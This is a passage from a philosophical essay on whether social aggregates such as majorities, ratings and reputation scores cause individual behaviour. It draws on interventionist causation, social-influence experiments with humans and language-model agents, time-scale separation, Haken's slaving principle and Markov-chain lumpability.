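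A young male macaque may overrate what the group thinks of him, step into a fight and get bitten. Interventions by animals with little power are less effective and more dangerous for them, which should help to correct such mistakes. The group may also be wrong, for example about an ageing male who has lost his strength but still receives signals from everyone. He judges the consensus correctly, and it lets him go on policing as long as nobody challenges him. Power in Flack's sense depends on the group's opinions, so it can be real even when those opinions are out of date. She compares it to a share price, which depends only loosely on what the company is worth. She expects a group that relies on such an aggregate to fail eventually if the aggregate no longer reflects the underlying facts, but the failure may take longer if the aggregate changes very slowly.

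## Whether a majority can be changed without changing its members

If 60 of the hundred agents hold opinion 1, raising the share to 0.7 requires changing the opinions of at least ten agents. Woodward thinks the share can still be a cause of what agent 17 does next. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner sees a serious problem for Woodward's theory, because the changes in those ten opinions might produce the whole effect on agent 17, and no experiment could separate their effect from the share's.

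### Baumgartner's argument

Woodward's original definition of an intervention, from 2003, includes a strict requirement. An intervention on X, as a test of whether X causes Y, must be statistically independent of every cause of Y whose influence doesn't run through X. A coin toss in a drug trial satisfies it because the coin has no connection with, say, the patients' ages. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that no change to a supervening property can meet this requirement. He writes about mental states and the brain states that underlie them, but the steps are the same for a majority:

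1. The hundred opinions at noon are a cause of agent 17's opinion at one o'clock.
2. The share at noon supervenes on those opinions without being identical to them, so nobody can change the share without changing at least one opinion.
3. The opinions make up the share and don't cause it, so they influence agent 17 by a causal path that doesn't run through the share.
4. An intervention on the share would therefore have to be independent of the opinions.
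5. Step 2 rules this out, so there is no possible intervention on the share.
6. On Woodward's definition, X causes Y only if some intervention on X is possible. The share is therefore not a cause of agent 17's opinion.

Kim's exclusion argument relies on the premise that events don't systematically have two complete causes. Baumgartner's doesn't, so it also applies to people who reject that premise.

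It doesn't help to leave the hundred opinions out of the model and list only the share and agent 17's opinion. On Woodward's definition, an intervention has to be independent of all the relevant causes in the world, including those a modeller has left out. For example, turning on a heater raises the reading on a thermometer and melts the butter on the table. Without Woodward's requirement, the definition would wrongly count the reading as a cause of the melting in a model that left out the room's temperature.

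Baumgartner disputes the claim, which he attributes to the philosophers Shapiro and Sober among others, that interventionism lets experiments show that an irreducible macro property has effects of its own. He doesn't conclude that minds or majorities have no effects. He thinks science should settle whether macro properties have micro effects, and he counts it against a theory of causation if it rules out such effects in advance.

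### Woodward's amended definition

In 2011, Woodward responded by writing an exception into the definition. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, sets out the new version. Something counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y if

- it causes X and overrides X's other causes;
- every causal path from it to Y goes through X, or through something related to X by supervenience or definition;
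- it is independent of all causes of Y that lie on other paths.

Researchers testing whether X causes Y should therefore hold fixed the ordinary causes of Y, as before, but not the states on which X or Y supervenes.

Suppose a canvasser persuades ten of the dissenters to switch, and the share rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Her visits work by changing ten opinions, but they still count as an intervention on the share as long as she has no contact with agent 17, because otherwise she might have changed its mind directly.

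Woodward defends the exception with the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of a low-density kind that promotes heart disease and a high-density kind that prevents it. Nobody studying how the total affects the heart would try to change it while holding both kinds fixed. (The example also shows that a sum can be a poor guide to effects, since the same rise in the total can be good or bad for the heart.) Similarly, researchers who vary whether patients take a pill don't try to hold the pill's chemistry fixed.

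Baumgartner agrees about cholesterol and pills, but he thinks these examples work only because the macro property is reducible. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its two kinds. Its effect on the heart is the same process as theirs, so neither can distort a test of the other. But if a mental state were distinct from its brain state and had powers of its own, there would be two influences that always varied together. Researchers normally control for one influence when they test another, and Baumgartner doesn't see why they shouldn't have to when one supervenes on the other.

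A share of opinions is reducible to the individual opinions, just as total cholesterol is reducible to its components. Woodward's exception for majorities is therefore justified, and the canvasser's visits can show that the share affects agent 17. But this defence relies on the share being nothing more than the opinions, so it can't support the claim that a majority has an influence in addition to its members' influence.

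Baumgartner also objects that evidence plays no part in the result. In one diagram of the hundred agents, the opinions and the share each have an arrow to agent 17's later opinion. In another, only the opinions do, and the share is a by-product with no effect on that later opinion. We could tell the two diagrams apart only by changing the share while keeping every opinion the same, which is impossible. The amended definition nevertheless always selects the diagram with the extra arrow. Baumgartner says we could equally well adopt a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible.

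Even with the extra arrow, the macro property has a separate influence only on its immediate effects. If the majority at noon affects what agent 17 hears at lunch, and what the agent hears changes its mind, then the share has its own arrow only to what the agent hears. From there, the share and the individual opinions affect the agent's mind by the same path.

Woodward replies that if two diagrams agree about the result of every possible intervention, they describe the same causal structure, and it makes no sense to ask which is true. This seems right for majorities, because the share and the opinions are not competing causes. Woodward's view also means that no experiment on a majority could refute a reductionist who accepts all of the interventionist's predictions.

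### What a delay can fix

Letting time pass between cause and effect removes Kim's circle but not Baumgartner's problem. Malaterre (2011), in *Making Sense of Downward Causation in Manipulationism*, considers the theory that cancer begins when disorder in a tissue makes its cells multiply. When he sets out Baumgartner's problem, he places the effect later than both the macro state and the micro state beneath it. The problem remains because it comes from the link between the share at noon and the opinions at noon, and checking on agent 17 an hour later doesn't change that link. Malaterre adds that such causal claims are false on a strict reading of Woodward's 2003 definition and ill-defined on a weaker one.

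Leaving agent 17 out of the count doesn't help either. The share among the other 99 agents supervenes on their opinions, just as the share among all hundred does, and Baumgartner's six steps apply to it unchanged.

### Experiments with visible counts

Researchers can, however, change a published figure without changing what anyone has chosen, and such a change can satisfy even Woodward's original definition. Most of the experimental evidence about majorities comes from studies that changed a display or a belief in this way.

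*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known study, the Music Lab experiment. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started at zero. One version of the experiment showed the songs in a random grid, and a second showed them in a list with the most downloaded at the top.

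In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Both the inequality and the variation between worlds were larger when the list put popular songs first. The researchers manipulated whether people could see the counts and how the page arranged the songs, but the counts were genuine.

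In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the download counts shown in a music market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. At first, people tended to follow the displayed counts, even though these contradicted the actual record of downloads. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the songs with the most appeal eventually recovered.

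It is less clear how seeing the download counts affected participants. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data as two decisions, whether to listen to a song and then whether to download it. They found that social influence mattered only for the first, which suggests that a high count drew attention to a song without making people who had heard it more likely to want it. That is a weaker effect than conformity, and part of it came from where the song appeared on the page. Many real websites have the same complication. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, an extra vote both signals approval and affects what other users see. *Good Question!* (2026), which randomised such votes, treats the two effects as entangled.

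In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave each new comment on a news site one false positive vote, one false negative vote, or no vote. The site's users vote comments up or down, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to UPI (2013). With a false positive vote, the first person to see the comment was 32% more likely to vote it up, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average.

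A fake negative vote on a comment led some users to add negative votes of their own and others to vote the comment up, as if to correct an injustice. The two reactions roughly cancelled out, so an average effect near zero doesn't show that nobody responded.

An extra vote might also change who votes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that he and his co-authors could partly check for this because they observed the same users repeatedly. The false votes led to more voting, but they found little sign that the votes attracted a different type of voter. Groups of users did give a larger or smaller proportion of positive votes, and the researchers concluded that a change of opinion was at least part of the effect.

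A few visible critics can also change people's attitudes and behaviour, whether or not most people agree with them. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, randomly varied the comments under a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million Americans. Compared with no comments, opposing comments increased reactions, comments and clicks on links by 15% to 43%, while supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation.

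### Correcting a belief about the majority

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, changed only what people believed about a majority. They privately asked roughly 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be free to work outside the home. Overall, 87% agreed, but most of the men underestimated how many others did. The researchers told a random half the true figure for their group. All the men could then sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and 32% of the informed men did, compared with 23% of the rest. A few months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

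The majority in favour existed before the experiment and was the same size afterwards, but more men knew about it. This is good evidence that beliefs about a majority affect behaviour, and it suggests that a large majority may have little influence while people are mistaken about it. But the figure the men heard was true, so if support in the group had been 40%, they would have heard 40%. Telling them the real figure therefore made it possible for the actual share to affect what they did.

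### Populations of language models

Researchers have recently run similar experiments on groups of AI agents, each a separate run of a language model (a program that generates text). An agent's only information about the others comes from its instructions, so an experimenter can control exactly what information it receives about the majority.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed agents the opinions of all the others in their group and measured how often they adopted each of two opinions. If $m$ is the share who hold opinion 1, most models fitted the curve

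$$P(\text{adopt opinion } 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta c) + 1\big], \qquad c = 2m - 1$$

Here $c$ is opinion 1's lead, which is 0.2 when the share is 0.6, and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from $-1$ to 1. The number $\beta$, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. With a share of 0.6, an agent adopts opinion 1 about 60% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and about 69% of the time if $\beta$ is 2. For small leads, $\tanh(\beta c)$ is close to $\beta c$, so each round of updating multiplies the lead by roughly $\beta$. A small majority therefore tends to grow if $\beta$ is above 1 and to shrink if it is below 1.

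For most models, the majority force got weaker as the group got larger, so there can be a critical size above which a group no longer reaches consensus. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to perception. An agent has to work out which opinion is ahead from a long list, so it responds to its own reading of the majority. A lead of 75% to 25% is easy to see in a list of any length, but a narrow lead gets harder to detect as the list grows.

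In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether inflating an article's selection count made agents more likely to select it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol saw the titles and abstracts of the 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and chose which to read in full. They also saw how many earlier agents in their group had supposedly selected each article. Chupilkin picked 20 articles of middling appeal and set up 20 groups of ten agents. Each of these articles started with five invented selections in half the groups and none in the other half. Agents selected these articles 60% of the time when they started with the invented selections and 14% of the time when they didn't. Each agent saw the articles in random order, so position on the page can't explain the difference.

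Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab design with 13 models and 168,480 agents, who read the lyrics of 48 new songs and recommended those they liked. The counts were genuine, as in the original. To measure the effect of seeing them, the researchers calculated

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is song $i$'s share of all recommendations in a group that saw counts, and $q_i$ is its share among agents who didn't. $D$ is zero if the counts make no difference. On average it was about nine times as large as for the human participants in Music Lab when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. More capable models tended to follow the counts less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the list put popular songs first. The comparison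 with humans is only rough, because people listened to the songs and the agents read words.

Hashemi and colleagues also checked whether popularity moved closer to the songs' appeal as more choices came in. Among humans it did in 15 of the 16 worlds, but among the models there was no consistent improvement. Van de Rijt's *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a correction can happen. Even if many people pick whatever is most popular, a substantial number may instead choose what they think is best. Their choices raise the better option's count, which gives others a reason to choose it too, and this can undo a misleading majority.

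### From the display to the majority

Reductionists can accept all of these results, since a counter on a screen and a list in an agent's instructions are both ordinary objects. But the inverted ranking is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that people conform because of what other individuals have done. Many visitors to that market followed downloads that nobody had made. A reductionist has to include the screen in the micro state, as Kim's argument already required for floods and newspapers.

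Interventionists can draw a stronger conclusion where a reliable counter exists. In the original Music Lab, every download raised the displayed count by one. If ten more people had downloaded a song, later visitors would have seen a higher number, and the experiments with false counts give good reason to think that more of them would have tried the song. Visitors saw no names, so it couldn't matter to them who the ten were. By Woodward's amended standard, the real total influenced later choices through the counter. But each visitor took part only once, and her download was added to the total only after she had chosen. The total influenced people it did not yet include, which falls short of a whole acting on its own parts. The Riyadh study comes closer, because each man belonged to the group whose opinion he heard about.

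These results give little support to the constraint-based view. A high count doesn't prevent anyone from downloading an unpopular song. The closest thing to a constraint in the song markets was the order of the list, which the researchers' software imposed.

Flack's tuning-based view fits the Riyadh study well, since the men changed their behaviour when their estimates changed. It fits the song markets less well. If Krumme and colleagues are right, a visitor may have clicked on a song because its high count drew her attention to it, without forming a view of what most people liked. Flack also has in mind components that work out the aggregate themselves, but in the song markets the website did the counting.

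The language models that received a full list of opinions had to count them themselves, and got worse at this as the list grew. With language models, an experimenter can also create a real majority among the other agents, by assigning opinions to 99 of them and reporting those opinions truthfully to the hundredth. The experimenter can then shuffle the opinions among the 99 to test whether it matters who holds which one.

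## What a difference in time scales shows and does not show

The download counts in the song markets rose with every download, but many aggregates that people respond to change far more slowly. Suppose a restaurant has 1,000 online reviews and an average rating of 4.2 stars. A new one-star review lowers the average by about 0.003 stars. Someone deciding where to eat tonight can treat the rating as a fixed part of her surroundings, like the restaurant's address, even though it is calculated entirely from reviews by customers like her.

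A system has time-scale separation if an aggregate changes much more slowly than the individual states that produce it. Whether this difference in speed is evidence of causal influence depends on why the aggregate is slow. If individuals adjust to the aggregate within days but it takes months to respond to them, it seems to influence them more than they influence it. Flack makes slowness one of her criteria for the strong form of downward causation, and some physicists say that slow variables "enslave" fast ones.

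### Two towns that hardly talk

An aggregate can change slowly simply because of who influences whom. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied nearly decomposable systems, which consist of groups whose members affect one another strongly and other groups only weakly. In a square table of all the influences, with a row and a column for each member, the large entries form blocks along the diagonal and the rest are close to zero.

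Imagine two towns of 50 people, each of whom has an opinion somewhere between 0 and 100. Every day, each person moves towards the average opinion in their own town and very slightly towards the average in the other:

$$x_i(t+1) = 0.5\,x_i(t) + 0.49\,m_{\text{own}}(t) + 0.01\,m_{\text{other}}(t)$$

Differences of opinion within a town halve every day. The gap between the two towns' average opinions shrinks by only 2% a day, so it takes about 34 days to halve. After a week, less than 1% of the disagreement within each town remains, but 87% of the gap between the towns does. From then on, the two averages describe the opinions of all hundred people almost perfectly.

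Ando and Simon showed that we can treat such a system as a set of independent groups plus an aggregate system with one variable per group. In the short run we can study each town separately, and in the long run we can follow only the averages. For economists, this justified studying part of an economy while ignoring its weak links to the rest. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how accurate the approximation is, which depends partly on the strongest coupling between groups. If people in the two towns gave the other town's average a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.01, and their own town's a weight of 0.3, the gap between the averages would shrink by 40% a day. It would close almost as quickly as the disagreements within each town, so there would be no long period in which the two averages were enough.

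The averages in this example change slowly because people pay so little attention to the other town. Only the residents' opinions hold an average in place. Near-decomposability therefore explains why an aggregate can change slowly and be useful for prediction, without assuming that it has any influence beyond that of the residents.

### Haken's slaving principle

The physicist Hermann Haken used much stronger language about slow variables. He founded synergetics, a mathematical theory of how systems with many parts organise themselves, whose standard examples include lasers and Bénard cells. *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?* (Haken, 2017) illustrates the theory with a swimming pool. A few swimmers can go in whatever direction they like. Above a critical density, swimmers get in one another's way so much that a few begin to swim in circles. Others join them, and anyone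 who then enters the pool has to do the same.

Haken calls the density of swimmers a control parameter. The circular motion provides the order parameter, a slow macro variable that is enough to describe the state of the whole pool. In his account, the order parameter also "prescribes the action of the individual parts". His slaving principle is that one or a few order parameters determine how the parts behave. Since the parts also jointly produce the order parameter, he speaks of circular causality. He acknowledges that many sociologists strongly object to the word "enslavement" because people are free to make their own decisions, and he allows that enslavement can vary in strength.

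Haken also gives criteria for recognising an order parameter. The order parameter concerns the system as a whole, especially the coordination between its parts. It changes slowly while the parts change fast, which researchers can check by disturbing each and timing the reaction. A change in the order parameter changes what the parts do, but a change in one part, or in a small minority, has practically no effect on the order parameter.

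The last criterion is easier to meet than it looks, because any average over many individuals is insensitive to a single one of them. If one of the hundred agents changes its opinion, the share $m$ changes by only 0.01, even if $m$ could jump from 0 to 1 in a second when everyone switched together. Measurements of speed don't establish the causal claim that a change in the order parameter changes the parts.

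In one of the best-known experiments on order parameters, the neuroscientist Scott Kelso asked people to move their two index fingers in parallel, faster and faster. At a certain speed, their fingers switched involuntarily to a symmetrical movement. The order parameter is the relative phase, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. Kelso (2025) asks how something as immaterial as a relative phase could steer neurons and muscles. He reports Haken's answer that there is no mathematical problem, because physical quantities and equations of motion describe both the phase and the individual components. This addresses the worry that the phase is too abstract to appear in physics, but not the reductionist's worry that the phase may do nothing that the two fingers and the nerves controlling them don't already do.

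### A score on a board

A simple model makes it easier to separate slowness from causal influence. A hundred traders work in a market. Let $x_i$ measure how honestly trader $i$ treats customers, and let $a_i$ be how honest she would be if the market had a reputation of zero. The market's reputation, $S$, is a running score on a board at the entrance. Traders behave better when the score is higher, because they have more to lose, and a clerk keeps adjusting the score towards the traders' average honesty $\bar x$:

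$$T\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -(x_i - a_i - kS), \qquad U\,\frac{dS}{dt} = -(S - \bar x)$$

The number $k$ measures how strongly the traders respond to the score. If the score stayed fixed, each trader's distance from her target, $a_i + kS$, would shrink to about 37% of its size in time $T$. Similarly, if average honesty stayed fixed, the score's distance from it would shrink to about 37% of its size in time $U$. A disturbance that "fades in a day" is one that shrinks to about 37% of its size in a day. Let $T$ be 1 day, $U$ be 100 days and $k$ be 0.8.

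Since the traders adjust a hundred times faster than the score, we can treat them as having already adjusted. Setting $dx_i/dt$ to zero gives $x_i \approx a_i + 0.8\,S$, so their average is $\bar a + 0.8\,S$, where $\bar a$ is the average of the $a_i$. Putting this into the equation for the score leaves a single equation for the whole market:

$$U\,\frac{dS}{dt} \approx -\big[(1-k)\,S - \bar a\big]$$

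Removing the fast variables this way is the simplest form of the slaving principle. The score now returns to equilibrium in $U/(1-k) = 100/0.2 = 500$ days. Solving the two original equations exactly gives 504 days, so the approximation is accurate to within 1%.

The score takes 500 days rather than 100 because the traders help to keep it where it is. If a clerk records a score 1 too high, the traders become about 0.8 more honest within a few days. The score is then only 0.2 above what their behaviour justifies, so it falls at a fifth of the speed it would if their behaviour had not changed. Even after 500 days, the traders are about 0.3 more honest than they would have been without the clerk's mistake.

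Briefly disturbing the traders has much less effect than briefly disturbing the score, which affects the traders for more than a year. If one trader has a bad morning and her honesty drops by 1, she recovers in about a day. During that day the average is 0.01 lower, which lowers the score by roughly 0.0001. Even if all hundred have an equally bad morning, the score falls by only about 0.01.

That asymmetry doesn't last if the change in the traders is permanent. The score eventually settles at $\bar a/(1-k)$, which is five times the average of the $a_i$. If every trader becomes more honest by nature, so that each $a_i$ rises by 1, the score ends up 5 points higher. If the $a_i$ stay the same, the score ends up at the same level whatever the clerk once wrote on the board. The score therefore strongly influences how the traders behave this year, but their own inclinations and how strongly they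 respond to the score determine where the score and their behavior end up.

The causal claim is unusually secure here, because the clerk can change the score without changing any trader. Even by Woodward's original definition, the clerk's mistake is an intervention on the score, provided that he doesn't also tell the traders to behave. But this is possible only because the score isn't an aggregate of the traders' present behaviour. If nobody tampers with it, it is a weighted average of their past behaviour,

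$$S(t) = \frac{1}{U}\int_{-\infty}^{t} e^{-(t-s)/U}\,\bar x(s)\,ds$$

in which what happened 100 days ago counts 37% as much as what is happening today. Two markets whose traders behave identically this morning can have different scores. So the score doesn't supervene on what the traders are doing now, and a reductionist can simply add the board to the micro state, as she would a newspaper.

Many institutions resemble the board in this respect. Laws, contracts and accounts preserve the results of what people did earlier, and people can alter these records without first changing everyone's behaviour. The records are good examples of slow causes, but they are things that individuals have made and left behind rather than properties that the individuals jointly have at the time.

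### Taking the board away

Now suppose that the market has no board, and that each trader responds directly to how honest the traders are on average. The score $S$ becomes the average $\bar x$ itself, and nothing in the market stores the past except the traders' own behaviour. The equations for a trader's distance from the average, and for the average, are

$$T\,\frac{d(x_i-\bar x)}{dt} = -\big[(x_i-\bar x)-(a_i-\bar a)\big], \qquad T\,\frac{d\bar x}{dt} = -\big[(1-k)\,\bar x-\bar a\big]$$

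If one trader departs from her usual position relative to the others, she returns to it in $T$, or one day. The average takes $T/(1-k)$, or five days, to return to its usual level, even though every trader adjusts to what the others are doing within a day. When all of them become less honest together, each sees that the others have too, and this slows everyone's recovery. Mathematicians call a pattern of joint movement that fades at a single rate a mode, and the feedback alone has produced a slow one.

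The slow mode becomes slower as the traders respond more strongly to one another. The average takes 100 days to recover if $k$ is 0.99 and 500 days if $k$ is 0.998, while individual departures from it still fade in a day. At $k = 1$ the average doesn't recover at all. Schmietendorf explains that time scales also separate when the control parameter brings a system to one of the critical points that interest Haken, and that the few slow modes then become the order parameters. Haken pictures the order parameter as a ball in a valley that gradually flattens, so that small random kicks move the ball a long way. Beyond the critical point two new valleys appear, which in the pool represent swimming clockwise and swimming anticlockwise.

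With $k$ at 0.998, the market without a board has a slow mode that lasts about as long as the one in the market with a board. Someone who only watched average honesty drift back to normal over a year or two could easily mistake one market for the other. An experiment that made all the traders less honest for one morning would distinguish them. The drop would take 500 days to fade in the market without a board, but traders in the market with one would be almost back to normal within a week, because the score would hardly have moved.

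The average in the market without a board belongs to the traders themselves, so it is a better example than the board of a whole that might act on its parts. But nobody can change that average without changing at least one trader, so Baumgartner's objection applies in full. An average that takes 500 days to recover depends on the traders just as completely as one that takes five. The board avoids the objection only because it is a separate object. Slowness alone never makes an aggregate both a property of the traders and something we can change independently of them.

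### Two readings of the slaving principle

The philosopher Achim Stephan distinguishes two readings of the slaving principle. On the descriptive reading, a few order parameters are enough to represent the system's macroscopic behaviour. On the causal reading, the macroscopic thing an order parameter represents determines what the parts do. Stephan considers it a fallacy to infer the causal claim from the descriptive one without further argument, the same kind of fallacy as inferring "because of this" from "after this".

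The market example shows why the move fails. In both versions, after the traders have had a few days to settle, we can work out how honest each one is from a single slow number and her own fixed inclination, so the descriptive reading is true of both. But it is only in the version with the board that someone can change the slow number while leaving all the traders as they were.

An equation that links the order parameter to the parts doesn't have a causal direction either. From $x_i \approx a_i + 0.8\,S$ we can calculate trader 17's honesty if we know the score, and we can just as easily calculate the score if we know her honesty:

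$$S \approx \frac{x_{17}-a_{17}}{0.8}$$

The influence runs mostly from the market's reputation score to trader 17. We know this because we know what would happen if someone changed either one, and the equation for the settled state does not include that information.

Schmietendorf agrees that even strong experimental confirmation of the descriptive claim doesn't establish the causal one. She then considers how slaving would fit two of the philosophical accounts. On Bedau's account, slaving is a harmless form of downward causation, like a traffic jam slowing the cars in it. An equation for an order parameter isn't a shortcut in his sense, because it omits details that a complete explanation would include. But the same pattern often appears regardless of the starting state or the details of the parts, which Bedau calls robust emergence.

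The view that wholes constrain their parts would support the causal reading. But synergetics begins with equations that completely specify how the parts behave, so its success is no evidence for the gap that Bishop and Ellis see in the micro laws. Schmietendorf concludes that circular causality and slaving are compelling as explanations, but that we shouldn't presume order parameters have causal powers of their own. This seems right, and it also applies to any social aggregate when the main reason for thinking it has such powers is that it changes slowly.

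### When the aggregate changes quickly

Eliminating the fast variables stops working if the aggregate is not much slower than the individuals. Suppose the clerk updates the board quickly enough that $U$ is 1 day, the same as $T$. The approximation then predicts that a disturbance to the score will fade in 5 days, but the exact calculation gives 9.5 days. The traders no longer settle before the score moves, so we can't infer what they are doing from the score alone.

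*Constructive Complexity and Artificial Reality* (1994) describes a different kind of failure in networks of chaotic elements, where tiny differences between elements grow rapidly. Order can form at the top level, but the elements later destroy it in what the paper calls a "revolt" against the slaving principle. So a few variables that once described a system well may not continue to do so.

The ecologist John Harte and his colleagues have developed a method for systems whose aggregates are changing fast. It began with a theory that predicts, for example, how many species in a forest are rare and how many are common, using only a few totals such as the number of species and the number of individual plants. Many distributions fit the same totals, so the theory uses maximum-entropy inference to select the flattest one, which assumes nothing beyond those totals.

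*DynaMETE* (Harte, Umemura and Brush, 2021) reports that the theory works well in relatively undisturbed ecosystems and generally fails in rapidly changing ones. Moths at the less disturbed sites at Rothamsted, a research station in England, follow the predicted distribution of common and rare species, but more disturbed sites have fewer rare species. The increase in the number of species with area differed markedly from the prediction in a Californian pine forest after a fire, but not at a site unburned for decades. The original theory assumes that the totals change slowly enough for their present values to be sufficient. DynaMETE also accounts for how fast they are changing.

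The same could be true of a majority. If 60% of a population has supported a policy for twenty years, most supporters are probably settled in their views. If support was 30% last month and is 60% now, at least half of today's supporters are recent converts, and some may be wavering. We can therefore infer less about the individuals from a 60% share when it has just doubled.

Harte and his colleagues generalised the method in 2024, in *Dynamical theory of complex systems with two-way micro-macro causation*. Their micro rules, called transition functions, can depend on the aggregates as well as on individual states. The inferred distribution of individual states $x$, given the aggregates $X$, has the form

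$$R(x \mid X) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_\mu \lambda_\mu\, f_\mu(x, X)\Big)$$

Here each $f_\mu$ is a quantity whose average the distribution has to match, and some of these quantities are the transition functions. The numbers $\lambda_\mu$ make the averages match, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Scale Modeling of Healthcare Norms and Patient Features Dynamics*, use this version of the theory to study tuberculosis treatment. They count the presence of $X$ in the transition functions as downward causation.

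An epidemic is a convenient illustration. Suppose people reduce their social contacts when they hear that cases are rising. Starting with the number of cases, its rate of change and a distribution of contacts across the population, a modeller would repeat four steps:

1. Use the rate of change to work out the number of cases a short time later.
2. Put the new number into the rules for how people behave and how the disease spreads.
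3. Average those rules over the distribution of contacts to find the new rate of change.
4. Find the flattest distribution of contacts that fits the new number of cases and its new rate of change.

The averaging in step 3 matters because the rules are usually nonlinear. If a person's effect on the epidemic is proportional to the square of her number of contacts, and half the population has no contacts while the other half has ten, the average effect is proportional to 50. Applying the rule to the average person, who has five contacts, would give only 25.

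In a worked example with few variables, the 2024 paper finds that influence in both directions can slow a system's recovery from disturbances and turn random shocks into long, slow fluctuations. It can also produce hysteresis, which means that the state of a system depends on past conditions as well as present ones. The market with a board shows a mild form of hysteresis. If every $a_i$ rises by 1 for 100 days and then returns to its old value, the score climbs by about 0.9 and is still about 0.7 above its starting level 100 days later. The effect eventually disappears, but it could be permanent in a system with more than one stable state.

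These effects are worth looking for, but they can't show that an aggregate is a cause. Recovery is also slow in the market without a board, where traders respond only to one another. The method of Harte and his colleagues assumes two-way influence, because the modeller decides whether $X$ appears in the rules. It calculates what such influence would lead to. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Hybrid theory offers new way to model disturbed complex systems* (2024), the ecological version could explain changes in species distribution in a heavily disturbed forest in Panama. Harte says in the article that the theory "may not be right" and needs testing in many kinds of system, beginning perhaps with a combustion tank.

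### Does the aggregate have to be slow?

Slowness is not sufficient for downward causation. If the traders stop caring about the board, so that $k$ is 0, the score is still a slow and accurate record of how they have behaved, but it has no effect on them. Slowness also doesn't make something a whole. One stubborn trader who takes years to change her ways may be the slowest thing in the market, and the others may all adapt to her, but she is still one of the parts. Speed makes no difference to the exclusion argument either. If the micro state at noon is enough to produce what happens next, it is enough however long the average has been stable.

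An aggregate doesn't have to change slowly to be a cause either, at least for an interventionist. When the clerk updates the board as quickly as the traders adjust, raising the score by 1 still makes them more honest, by about 0.36 at the peak, between the first and second day. This is less than half the effect of the same increase on the slow board, and it fades much sooner.

The tuning-based view gives a stronger reason to require slowness, because agents need time to form their estimates. Flack requires an aggregate to change slowly compared with both the behaviour that produces it and the computation agents use to estimate it. Suppose a new trader needs 30 days to learn how honest the market is. On the slow board, more than 90% of a disturbance remains after 30 days, so what she has learned is still useful. In the market without a board, with $k$ at 0.8, less than 1% remains, so she would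 be adjusting to a disturbance that had almost disappeared. But agents who learn quickly can tune to aggregates that don't last long. Haken describes concert audiences who begin to clap in rhythm, and each listener can pick up the beat within a few claps.

A slow aggregate is also easier to test. Hodgkin and Huxley had to clamp a neuron's voltage to hold it constant. To test whether the traders respond to the board, an experimenter can change the score once and watch them for a week, because only about 2% of the change will fade in that time.

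## Which coarse-graining, if any, is the right one

The market clerk kept a score based on the honesty of all the traders. He could instead have used only the traders at even-numbered stalls, and that score would also have depended entirely on what individuals did. Any rule for grouping micro states defines a macro variable, so we need a reason to prefer "the majority" to an arbitrary grouping.

In the model of a hundred agents, suppose that 30 of the 50 even-numbered agents hold opinion 1. If 60 of all 100 agents hold it, the number of even-numbered agents who hold it rises at the next step with probability 0.2 and can't fall. If only 40 of all 100 hold it, that number falls with probability 0.3 and can't rise. So the number of even-numbered agents who hold opinion 1 is not enough to predict its own next value.

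The current total is enough to give the probabilities for the next total. When the total is 60, it rises with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays the same, whichever agents make up the 60. The total is also enough at a 50–50 split, even though the split's effect on agent 17 depended on agent 17's own opinion. Whichever agent has the next turn will switch, so the total rises or falls with probability 1/2 each.

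A macro variable with this property is closed. For random processes whose next state depends only on the present one (Markov chains), the technical term is lumpability. Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, use the textbook condition. Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability of going from micro state $x$ to micro state $y$ in one step, and let a coarse-graining sort the micro states into cells, one for each macro value. The coarse-graining is lumpable if, for every pair of cells $A$ and $B$,

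$$\sum_{y \in B} P(x,y) = \sum_{y \in B} P(x',y) \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ in } A$$

In words, every realisation of one macro value has the same chance of leading to any other macro value.

### Dynamics that mesh

The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield describes the deterministic version in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2011). A rule $T$ takes each micro state to the next one. The micro and macro dynamics mesh if $T$ sends all the micro states in any one cell to a single cell. Coarse-graining and then moving forward in time then gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order.

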